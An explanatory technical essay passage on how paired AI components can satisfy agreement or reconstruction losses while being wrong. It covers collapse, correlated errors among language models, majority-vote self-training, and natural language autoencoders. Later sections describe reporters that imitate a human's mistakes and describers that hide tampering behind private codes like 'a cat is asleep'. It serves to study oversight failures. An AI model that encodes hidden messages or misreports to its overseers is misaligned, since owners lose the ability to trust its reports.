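This account assumes linear networks, data that vary equally in all directions and a symmetric predictor, so it may not fully apply to real networks. Tian and colleagues tested it by replacing the trained predictor with one set directly by a formula based on the theory. On ImageNet this gave 72.4% accuracy, compared with 72.5% for a trained two-layer predictor and 69.9% for a trained linear one. This is good evidence that the theory describes at least part of how real networks behave.

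### Variance and covariance terms

A stop-gradient prevents collapse indirectly. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, put a price on collapse instead. They keep the squared distance between matching outputs and add two regularizers. For a batch Z of lists with d numbers each,

v(Z) = average over the d outputs of max( 0, 1 − √(variance + 0.0001) )

c(Z) = (1/d) × sum of the squared covariances between different outputs

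The first term penalizes any output whose standard deviation (the square root of its variance) falls below 1. The second penalizes outputs that vary together, and it counts each pair twice. Using the standard deviation matters because the slope of the variance approaches zero as an output becomes constant, so a term based on variance would have the weakest effect when collapse is closest.

The total loss multiplies the distance and variance terms by 25 and the covariance term by 1. Here are three ways in which a component with two outputs could respond to four scenes:

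| Outputs for the four scenes | v | c | 25v + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) each time | 0.99 | 0 | 24.75 |
| (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first component has collapsed completely. The second has collapsed partially because its second output copies its first, which the variance term does not detect. Only the third uses both outputs.

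On ImageNet, every version of VICReg that Bardes and colleagues trained with neither the variance term nor the covariance term collapsed. Accuracy was between 56% and 58% with the variance term alone, and between 67% and 69% with both terms. So the variance term prevents collapse, but without the covariance term, redundancy among the outputs still lowers accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

VICReg regularizes each side separately, so the two sides don't need to share parameters or structure. In one test, the two sides were networks with different designs, and accuracy was still 66.2%. A detector and a reporter are more like that pair than like two identical networks.

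Contrastive learning, an older family of methods, prevents complete collapse by pushing the outputs for different images apart. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) showed that partial collapse happens there too. It attributed this to heavy alteration of the images and to a tendency of training to favour solutions whose outputs vary in only a few directions.

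### What has changed since 2025

Both the explanation and the remedies have changed since these experiments. De Melo Costa and colleagues describe the start of training in terms of a drive, which makes outputs grow, and a decay, which makes them shrink. Each direction of the output escapes collapse if its drive is larger than its decay. For the toy pair with a predictor, the drive is p and the decay is 1.1p², so the ratio of drive to decay is 1/(1.1p), which is above 1 exactly when p is below 0.91, as before. The newer theory also explains partial collapse, because the number of directions whose ratio exceeds 1 limits how many can grow. The predicted boundary held in more than 800 configurations of small networks for tabular data. The theory covers only the early phase, when outputs are still close to zero.

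Ponce and colleagues proved that training with a stop-gradient does not, in general, minimise the original loss or any other smooth function. The same is true of a popular variant in which the target is a slowly moving average of the network's past parameters. In 10,000 simulated runs with one-dimensional input, 82.0% of the stop-gradient runs and 92.8% of the moving-average runs reached a useful solution, and the rest collapsed to zero. On real video, accuracy rose and later fell with the stop-gradient, but levelled off with the moving average. They concluded that the networks learn something, but that it is "still unclear exactly what".

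The predictor may be doing a job that an explicit term could do instead. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* (2025) replaces SimSiam's predictor with the information term that the paper takes it to stand in for. The network didn't collapse, and accuracy was 88.43%, compared with 89.68% for the original. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) makes a similar argument from probability. The joint likelihood of two outputs is the likelihood of the second given the first, times the likelihood of the first. Training on prediction alone uses only the conditional likelihood and omits the likelihood of the first output, which keeps that output from collapsing.

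Balestriero and LeCun object that earlier safeguards can be fully satisfied while the outputs are still degenerate. Their new remedy, LeJEPA, replaces the stop-gradient and the moving average with one regularizer, SIGReg, which projects each batch of outputs onto many random directions and compares each projection with a bell curve. This pushes the outputs toward a bell-shaped distribution that is equally wide in every direction. LeJEPA reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a large network. Its training loss also tracked accuracy closely, whereas in SimSiam the collapsed network had the lowest loss.

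Balestriero and LeCun say that LeJEPA eliminates collapse by construction, but Das and Chaudhari (2026) dispute this in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*. They took batches of 256 lists of 64 numbers, confined the lists to fewer dimensions and adjusted them to score as well as possible on SIGReg. SIGReg's test accepted every batch confined to 48 dimensions and 90% of those confined to 32. Checking more random directions didn't help. Confining a batch to 48 dimensions makes its variance differ from one random direction to another, but in a batch of 256, chance causes almost as much variation (a variance of about 0.008, against 0.010 from confinement). In a batch of 1,024, chance contributes only 0.002, and the test then rejected the 48-dimensional batches.

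Das and Chaudhari built those collapsed batches to fool SIGReg, so the batches don't show that ordinary training leads to collapse. But they also found that the outputs of networks trained with LeJEPA had an effective dimension well below the full number of dimensions. Their own regularizer, PolarReg, compares the angles between pairs of outputs. It rejected every collapsed batch that SIGReg had accepted, and it raised final ImageNet accuracy by 1.8 points. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) still uses the older moving-average target, though it notes that this target gives no explicit control over how the outputs spread.

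### Outputs that vary with the wrong thing

This work makes outputs vary but doesn't make them vary with the right thing. If we randomly reassign the honest pair's outputs among the 100 vault scenes, in the same way for both components, the batch contains the same lists as before and the components still match. All three terms of the VICReg loss are therefore unchanged, even though the answers now have nothing to do with the diamond.

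A network would struggle to learn a random reassignment, but it could easily learn to answer "safe" by day and "stolen" by night. Das and Chaudhari's definition of collapse covers this case, because it includes features that match across views but carry too little information about the task. Neither a variance test nor the confidence term in contrast-consistent search would detect it.

These methods work so well on photographs partly because researchers choose the alterations. Cropping a picture or changing its colours usually leaves the subject recognisable, so the information that survives is mostly about the subject. The methods also rely on labels at the end. Chen and He's 67.7% is the score of a classifier that learned from labelled photographs which outputs mean which category. It could learn this because the stop-gradient had kept the categories distinguishable.

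Ruling out collapse is still useful in the vault example, because no number of labels can recover the diamond's location from a detector whose state has collapsed. A state that varies may contain that information, which could then be extracted with an anchor.

### When "no" is usually right

A constant answer can also be correct. If nobody touches the diamond for a month, an honest reporter answers "safe" in every scene, so its answers have zero variance. A reporter that is stuck on "safe" gives the same answers. To tell the two apart, the developer has to vary whether the diamond is safe, for instance by staging a theft in front of the camera, and see whether the answer changes.

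Forcing the answers to vary would encourage false answers here. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 scenes are thefts, and code the answer to "Has someone stolen the diamond?" as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The honest answers have a standard deviation of about 0.10. If a variance term penalizes any shortfall from a target of 0.5, the maximum for yes-or-no answers, the penalty is 0.40 for the honest answers and 0.50 for answering "no" every time. There is no penalty for answering "yes" to 500 scenes, even though at least 490 of those answers are false alarms. A developer could set a lower target, but would have to know roughly how common thefts are.

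When events are rare, always answering "no" produces few mistakes, even when training uses correct labels. Only 10 of the 1,000 scenes in this archive show a theft, so "always no" is right 99% of the time. A reporter that catches 8 of the 10 thefts but raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 990 scenes makes about 52 mistakes, against 10 for "always no". Training that counts all mistakes equally would therefore favour "always no". Adding a consistency loss can make this worse. If one component catches the 8 thefts and the other catches none, they can agree on those scenes by both answering "no".

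Class balancing counters this by giving both kinds of scene the same total weight. Each theft counts as 50 scenes and each other scene as about half a scene, so each group has a total weight of 500. "Always no" then has a weighted error of 50%, while the imperfect reporter's is 12.5%, the average of its 20% miss rate and 5% false alarm rate. The weights also inflate the reporter's probabilities of theft. When a reporter trained this way gives a 50% probability of theft, the probability at the archive's true rate is 1%, so its owner needs to convert the figure before acting on it.

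Balancing by weight requires knowing which scenes are thefts. Some clustering methods balance without labels. One of these, SwAV, described by Chen and He and by Bardes and colleagues, spreads images as evenly as it can over a set of groups. This prevents collapse, but an even split of the 1,000 scenes into two groups would put at least 490 ordinary scenes in with the thefts, so the split would have to be based on something other than theft. Balancing doesn't help with tampered footage either, because changing the weight of the "safe" class doesn't correct the wrong labels in it.

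## Both components make the same mistake

The vault pair that misses night thefts gives answers that vary with the input, so a variance term doesn't penalize it. Agreement between two components is weaker evidence that they are right if they often make the same mistake, and training them to agree can change how often they do.

### What a match is worth

Suppose two components each answer yes or no, and each is wrong on 10% of scenes. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of scenes and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They therefore agree on 82% of scenes, and an agreed answer is wrong only 0.01/0.82 ≈ 1.2% of the time, so their agreement is good evidence that the answer is right.

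Now let their errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means that they always make mistakes together. Then

share of scenes on which both are wrong = 0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

If the two components' errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 6.4% of scenes. Each is also wrong alone on 3.6%, so they disagree on 7.2% and agree on 92.8%. An agreed answer is therefore wrong 0.064/0.928 = 6.9% of the time.

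| Errors of the two components | Scenes on which they agree | Agreed answers that are wrong | Scenes with at least one mistake | Share of those that a comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 82% | 1.2% | 19% | 95% |
| Correlation of 0.6 | 92.8% | 6.9% | 13.6% | 53% |
| Identical | 100% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

Each component has the same accuracy in every row. A developer who saw only the agreement rates would probably prefer the last pair, but its agreement is no evidence that an answer is correct, because agreed answers are wrong as often as either component's answers alone.

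The last row shows the result if training forces full agreement without correcting anything, for instance by teaching one component to copy the other. Training could also do better or worse. The independent pair disagrees on 18% of scenes. If training changes only those answers, both components end up wrong on 1% of scenes if it always settles on the correct answer, and on 19% if it always settles on the incorrect one. The agreement rate is 100% either way, so after training for agreement, we can't use it to tell which of these happened.

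### Two views of one scene

There is an exception, but it requires the components to have different inputs. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, studied data that come in two parts, or views, such as the words on a web page and the words in links that point to it. A separate classifier is trained on each view. Both start from a few labelled pages. Each then labels the new pages it is most confident about, and both learn from the enlarged set.

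In Blum and Mitchell's experiment, the classifiers had to identify course home pages among 1,051 pages from four computer science departments. Thirty rounds of co-training, starting from 12 labeled pages, reduced the page classifier's error from 12.9% to 6.2%. The link classifier improved less, from 12.4% to 11.6%. A combined classifier, which multiplied the two classifiers' probabilities, improved from 11.1% to 5.0%. Always answering "no" would have given a 22% error. These figures are averages over five random splits of a single dataset, and Blum and Mitchell say that more experiments are needed to establish how the method behaves in general.

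Blum and Mitchell's theory requires each view to be sufficient to determine the label. It also requires the views to be conditionally independent given the label, so that once we know the label, one view gives no further information about the other. They note that if the two views are identical, the unlabelled examples may not help.

Suppose the vault also has a microphone, and one component receives the footage while the other receives the sound recording. If we draw a line between a piece of footage and a recording whenever the two can occur together, components that never disagree must give the same answer at both ends of every line, and therefore throughout any connected group. With conditional independence, any footage of a theft can occur with any recording of a theft, so all the thefts form one connected group. The safe scenes form another, and sufficiency guarantees that no line joins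 the two. Each group can get either answer, so there are only 2² = 4 ways to agree everywhere, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ for 100 scenes without the two conditions. The four ways, which Blum and Mitchell also list, are the truth, the truth with the words swapped, always "safe" and always "stolen".

But at night the footage is dark and the building is quiet. If dark footage occurs only with quiet recordings, the scenes fall into four groups (safe by day, safe at night, stolen by day and stolen at night), and the two components can agree on every scene in 2⁴ = 16 ways. One of those ways is to call every night theft "safe". The shared error is possible again because the views now have the time of day in common as well as the label.

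Tampering breaks the sufficiency condition instead. The same footage of a diamond on its pedestal now occurs sometimes with audio of a quiet room and sometimes with audio of a thief at work. An audio component that correctly answers "stolen" will disagree with the video component, and a consistency loss penalises it for disagreeing.

Blum and Mitchell also proved that, under conditional independence, one weak classifier and enough unlabelled data can suffice to train a good classifier on the other view. The weak classifier's mistakes are independent of the other view given the true label, so they act like random noise in the training labels and average out. Mistakes that cluster at night would not average out, and the other component would learn them. Blum and Mitchell thought conditional independence somewhat plausible for web pages, since different people usually write a page and the links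 to it, but they remarked that their theorem suggests it is less plausible than it seems.

### A bound on error from disagreement

In 2001, Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, turned this idea into a limit on error that a developer can compute without labels. Take the scenes for which the footage component answers "stolen", and let d be the share of them on which the sound component disagrees. With plenty of data, the result is

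sound component's error rate on real thefts ≤ d / (1 − 2d)

Let q be the share of those scenes that really are thefts, and let e be the rate at which the sound component misses thefts. Because the views are independent given the label, it misses these thefts at the same rate e as any others. Missed thefts alone therefore make up a share q × e of the scenes, which can't be more than d, so e is at most d/q. Dasgupta and colleagues show that q is at least 1 − 2d, which gives the bound. The same reasoning applies to the answer "safe".

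The bound can be loose. If half of all scenes are thefts and each component is independently wrong 10% of the time, d is 18% and the bound is 28%. The bound tightens as disagreement falls, and at d = 2% the error is at most 2.1%.

For each answer, the components must also agree more often than not, which means d must be below one half. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to trivial pairs. For example, if both components always answer "safe", there are no "stolen" answers from which to compute d. High overall agreement doesn't guarantee that the condition is met. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scenes are thefts, and each component independently catches 80% of thefts and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other scenes. They agree on about 98% of all scenes, but when one answers "stolen", the other does so only about 36% of the time, mostly because the false alarms don't coincide.

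The number of unlabelled scenes must be large relative to the complexity of the rules the components can learn. Otherwise, both could memorise the same arbitrary pattern of answers. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the components' "safe" answers correspond to safe scenes or unsafe ones, so the developer needs a few labels to find out.

Because the bound holds for every pair of rules, it covers pairs that a developer has selected or trained for their agreement. Agreement is still evidence after training on it, because the bound assumes that the components can coordinate only through the true label. A detector and a reporter are at the opposite extreme, since the reporter reads the detector's state. Two heads on one world model are in much the same position. Even for data with two real views, Dasgupta and colleagues call the independence assumption "at best only approximately true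 in practice".

### Where shared errors come from

Shared training data can lead both components to make the same mistake. If the archive contains no night thefts, or if someone has labelled the night thefts "safe", the two components can fail on the same scenes even when they are trained separately. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), which studies how to choose language models to combine, starts from the premise that similar data or architectures tend to produce correlated errors.

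Two components can also make the same mistake because they share a pretrained base. *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI* (ryan_greenblatt, 2021) proposes having a copy of a language model judge whether the model's answers are truthful, then training the model to get more favourable verdicts. Greenblatt predicts that the model would probably learn a style that looks more truthful to itself, but is unsure how much actual truthfulness would improve. A commenter had heard of unpublished experiments in which similar training helped. However, a false belief that both copies inherited would pass this test every time.

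The most direct way for two components to come to share mistakes is to train one on the other's outputs. A reporter trained on a detector's verdicts is rewarded for reproducing the wrong ones too, though it may not reproduce all of them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained larger language models on answers from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. After this training, the large model correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the small model got wrong but that the large model could answer when trained on correct labels. The large model gained more from the small model's answers when the two had been less alike beforehand (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy).

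### How often language models share mistakes

When two language models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance, so their errors are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using published answers from two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The first covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the second covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. On the first leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices among the wrong options. On the second, the rate was 60%, compared with 33.3%.

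Random choice is too low a baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and two unrelated people might both pick them. But shared errors, whatever their cause, still mislead a developer who treats a match as confirmation.

Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, agreed on errors more often, by about 7 percentage points in each case on the larger leaderboard. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these connections. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

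They also used one model's answers to mark another's, which is close to what a consistency loss does. Every model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

Goel and colleagues measured similarity with a formula that removes the agreement we would expect from accuracy alone:

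similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For two yes-or-no components that are each right 90% of the time, the expected agreement is 82%. An observed agreement of 92.8% gives 0.108/0.18 = 0.6, the correlation in the table above. The full version uses the models' probabilities for each option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, but controlling for accuracy still left correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when compared only with models from other developers. The evidence is correlational, and nearly all of it comes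 from multiple-choice questions.

Studies from 2026 also found correlated errors in newer models and on other kinds of question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found average error correlations of 0.46 on a mixture of tasks and 0.38 on a harder test. Correlations were only slightly higher within model families than across them (0.53 against 0.46 on the mixture). In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated quantities, and their average errors on each item had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families, so changing suppliers may do little to make errors independent.

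On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from these questions.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an analysis by Kohli in which nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes. The standard formula for the number of independent votes is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation, so a correlation of about 0.44 reduces nine votes to two. By the same formula, the vault pair, with a correlation of 0.6, counts as 1.25 votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question picked the same wrong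 option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

Chen also shows that pairwise correlations do not determine how often a whole group fails together. For instance, three components might each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. If all three are independent, they are all wrong on one scene in eight. But if the number of wrong components is always odd, every pair is still uncorrelated, and all three are wrong on one scene in four. In Chen's data, 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the 95% interval for the observed rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

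### Training on the majority answer

These measurements concern models that developers didn't train to agree with one another. Experiments that do reward agreement often use a single model. The model answers a question many times, and training uses the most common answer as the label and rewards every answer that matches it. According to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the most common answer can serve as a training signal because it tends to be more accurate than a single answer.

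Whether this works on a given question depends on how often the model already answers it correctly. Suppose the question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A majority of 33 independent answers is right about 88% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If the model starts at 40%, the majority of 33 is right about 12% of the time and the majority of 101 about 2%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates random variation in the sampled answers from error in the model's most common answer. More votes reduce the first but can't correct the second, and without outside information there is generally no way to identify the questions where the most common answer is wrong.

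Training then makes the majority larger. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong majority answer earns the reward while correct answers earn nothing, which makes the next vote more lopsided. If each round multiplied the odds of the majority answer by 1.5, an answer that started at 60% would reach 99% after ten rounds. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of the model's most common answer goes to 1 under this kind of reward, whether or not the answer is right.

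Wang and colleagues observed this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on 30 problems from a mathematics competition. The model answered each problem 32 times per round. The share of its answers that matched the majority rose throughout training and approached 100%. The majority answers were almost all wrong from start to finish, and the model's accuracy eventually fell to zero.

The problems were very hard for such a small model, so this is close to a worst case. But larger models can also gain agreement without a matching gain in accuracy. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B trained on an earlier year's problems, the majority's share rose much faster than in training with correct labels, and accuracy did not improve to match.

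*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) includes an example in which a shared error had turned into collapse. After 846 training steps on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B gave "0" as its final answer to both a question about dissolving sugar and one about a spinning wheel, even though its written working contained the correct results (68.4 grams for the sugar). It received the full reward because all its final answers matched each other.

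The same method often works for a while. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that the method initially kept pace with training on correct labels, then deteriorated in nearly all the settings tried, after about 1,000 steps in the most stable case. Wang and colleagues also report lasting gains on an easier set of maths problems, including correct answers to some problems the original majority got wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain why majority rewards can substitute for checking answers, but treats the question of when label-free training works as unsettled. It also notes that some gains may come from test questions in the training data, or from rewards that have little to do with correctness.

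### Choosing reporters that agree

A vault developer might try to use agreement more cautiously by training many reporters separately, on different data or from different random starting parameters, and keeping those that agree with the rest. The Alignment Research Center received such proposals in its contest and objected that they can help only if some of the reporters are already honest. If training mostly produces human simulators, for reasons a later section examines, selecting for agreement will favour them.

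Suppose eight of ten reporters are human simulators and two are honest. On the archive's 100 scenes, two reporters of the same kind always agree, while an honest reporter and a human simulator differ on the ten tampered scenes. A human simulator agrees with the other nine reporters on 97.8% of scenes on average, and an honest reporter on 91.1%, so the selection rule discards both honest reporters. Adding more reporters in the same proportions wouldn't help, since the human simulators all reproduce the same person's mistake.

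This objection to using agreement to select reporters doesn't rule out finding honest ones by other means, such as training methods that force reporters to differ. ARC thinks that including even one direct translator in the group would provide most of the benefit. The developer could then look for disagreement instead. A single honest reporter alongside nine human simulators would disagree with them on exactly the ten tampered scenes, and an owner who rejected every plan on which the reporters disagreed would reject all ten. The owner wouldn't need to know which reporter was honest, but would also reject some safe plans because a reporter made an ordinary mistake about them.

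## Both components use words in their own way

If both components swap "safe" and "stolen" in all their answers, the consistency loss doesn't change. When the answers are one word long, the vault's owner could discover the swap with a few checks. Longer reports allow codes that are harder to notice. Suppose the vault's detector has a describer and a reconstructor like Anthropic's. The describer turns the detector's state into a sentence, and the reconstructor turns the sentence back into the state. Whenever a thief has tampered with the camera, the describer writes "a cat is asleep beside the pedestal". The reconstructor has learned which state goes with that sentence, so it recovers the state almost perfectly. There is no cat, but the owner concludes from the sentence that the night was quiet and approves the plan.

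### What counts as a private convention

In a private convention, the partner's success depends on the wording, so changing "cat" to "dog" makes the reconstruction worse, but the wording is false or empty in its ordinary sense.

A paraphrase fails the second condition, because "the jewel has gone" is as true as "someone has stolen the diamond". Jargon can look like a code, but its meaning doesn't exist only between two trained components. An outsider who doesn't understand a guard's "code 4" can look it up in the guards' manual and find that it means a tampered camera. Noise fails the first condition. If the describer adds "it is raining" at random, the claim may be false, but changing it doesn't affect the reconstruction.

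Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, turns the two conditions into measurements. The first is a claim's grounding:

grounding = reconstruction score with the original text − score after changing only that claim

The score measures how similar the reconstructed activation is to the original, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A claim counts as grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a threshold, such as 0.05. ("Grounded" here means only that the reconstruction depends on the claim, which may still be false.) Checking each claim for truth as well gives four cases:

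| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction depends on it | Honest description | Possible private convention |
| Reconstruction doesn't depend on it | Accurate but unused detail | Noise |

The top right cell is marked "possible" because it also includes near misses. If one robber broke in and the describer writes "two robbers", changing the phrase to "two gardeners" would mislead any reader, since "two robbers" is nearly right. A convention is private only if readers other than the trained partner can't use it.

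### Two cases from 2017

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler found an early example in CycleGAN, a method for translating between two kinds of image. One network turned aerial photographs into street maps, another turned the maps back into photographs, and training penalized differences between the original and reconstructed photographs. The reconstructed photographs showed roof details that were not visible in the maps, because the first network had encoded them in a faint pattern of pixels that the second could decode.

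Kottur and colleagues studied two agents that communicated in symbols. One saw an object with a shape, a colour and a style, and the other had to find out two of these properties by asking. When the agents had many symbols, they scored almost perfectly by giving whole objects their own symbols, so the reply identified the object whatever the question was. When they had fewer symbols and the answering agent couldn't remember earlier turns, the symbols became more like words for particular colours and shapes.

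Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, traces games like this back to the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a signal's meaning is just the convention that sender and receiver settle into. A human reader is more likely to misread the signals when they are English words than when they are arbitrary symbols. The reader already has meanings for the words and won't suspect that the two components use them differently.

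### How the describer and reconstructor learn

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs), published in May 2026, are describer–reconstructor pairs that communicate in English. The describer, which Anthropic calls the activation verbalizer, receives a prompt that asks for an explanation, with an activation from the target model in place of one word. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the explanation and turns its final activation into an estimate of the original activation. Both components are trained to reduce the squared distance between the estimate and the original.

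Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the reconstructor by ordinary gradient descent on the squared distance. Gradients can't pass through a choice of words, so they train the describer by reinforcement learning. For the open models, the describer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reconstructor is a fixed scorer within each step, but it updates on every batch, so over many steps it learns to reconstruct activations from whatever the describer writes.

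An invented example shows how this can produce a code. Let the detector's state be +1 for a theft and −1 for a safe scene, with both equally common, and let the describer write either "fog" or "clear", words that have nothing to do with theft. By chance, the describer initially writes "fog" for 55% of thefts and 45% of safe scenes. The reconstructor's best estimate is therefore 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 after "fog" and −0.10 after "clear". For the next theft, writing "fog" gives a squared error of (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81, and writing "clear" gives (1 + 0.10)² = 1.21. Training makes "fog" more likely for thefts and, by the same arithmetic, "clear" more likely for safe scenes. The reconstructor then moves its two estimates further apart, which increases the advantage of these choices. Eventually the describer writes "fog" for every theft and "clear" for every safe scene, and the loss is zero.

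If the two words were "stolen" and "safe" instead, the same process could amplify a slight early preference for either the right or the wrong word, until the components always used both words correctly or had completely swapped their meanings.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the ratio of the loss to the variance of the activations. Always guessing the average activation gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. In the example, FVE rises from 0.01 to 1 as "fog" comes to mean theft, exactly as it would if the describer were learning to give accurate descriptions.

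### What keeps the text ordinary

Because the starting point matters, Anthropic gives both components a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off at a random point and writes summaries of what a language model would probably be attending to there. The describer then learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raises it to 0.6 to 0.8.

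In early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though their FVE went up. The summaries also have a drawback, since they are guesses by a model that is given the text but not the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their prompt is deliberately leading and that this introduces unknown biases.

Training also penalizes the describer for drifting from its warm start. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe the penalty as comparing the describer's current probabilities for the next word with its probabilities just after the warm start. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the difference. If the describer now always writes a word that had probability p just after the warm start, the divergence at that point is log(1/p).

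Suppose the describer has written "the diamond is", and that after the warm start it would have continued with "missing" 60% of the time and "safe" 5% of the time. The penalty is then 0.5 for always writing "missing", 3.0 for always writing "safe", and 13.8 for always writing a meaningless string with a probability of one in a million. The penalty therefore strongly discourages gibberish, but it favours the true word only as far as the warm start already did. If both words had a probability of 30%, each would have a penalty of 1.2, and the penalty would not favour the true one.

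The describer could also help the reconstructor by copying out the text that the target model was reading, but a length limit prevents this shortcut. An explanation has fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the training texts are longer. Some explanations quote sentences from the text, but quoting doesn't dominate.

### What the explanations convey

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested explanations in five settings where they could predict some of the information an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. For all three Claude models, explanations conveyed more of this information as training went on. Some of the gains were small, such as the improvement from 83% to 86% on one classification test for the Claude Opus 4.6 pair. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are more useful for comparing stages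 of training than for showing that the explanations contain information unavailable elsewhere.

Editing the explanations gives more direct evidence that the words have their usual meaning. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation suggested that it would use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit-related words in the explanation to mouse-related ones, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the reconstructions to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

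In another experiment, the system prompt promised a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This would be surprising if "reward" were a private code for something unrelated. But both experiments cover only a few words in situations that the researchers chose, and the second effect was sensitive to small changes in the setup.

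Anthropic reports that the explanations also helped AI auditors discover a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. The auditors succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with NLAs and in less than 3% without them. Neither group had access to the training data that created the motivation.

Many individual claims in the explanations are false. For example, one explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme are right more often than claims about details, and the rate of false claims stays roughly flat during training. Deleting true claims harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading explanations for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur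 at neighbouring words, and confirming findings with other methods.

They also looked for hidden codes by rewriting the explanations. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Summarizing them or removing contradictions lowered FVE much more, but those changes also remove information. The researchers conclude that there is little evidence of hidden messages so far, though they think enough further training would probably produce them.

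This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order, but weaker evidence against codes made of false claims. A French translation of "a cat is asleep beside the pedestal" still mentions a cat, and a reconstructor built from a language model may well treat "un chat" and "a cat" alike. To detect a code made of false claims, a researcher has to change what the text claims.

### Starting from false summaries

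To see how much the reconstruction score depends on truth, another group of researchers trained two pairs of components using Anthropic's released code and Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. They started one pair from ordinary summaries and the other from summaries Claude had written to be false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the resulting claims were true of 1,000 new texts.

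| Warm start | True claims before joint training | True claims after | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| False summaries | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

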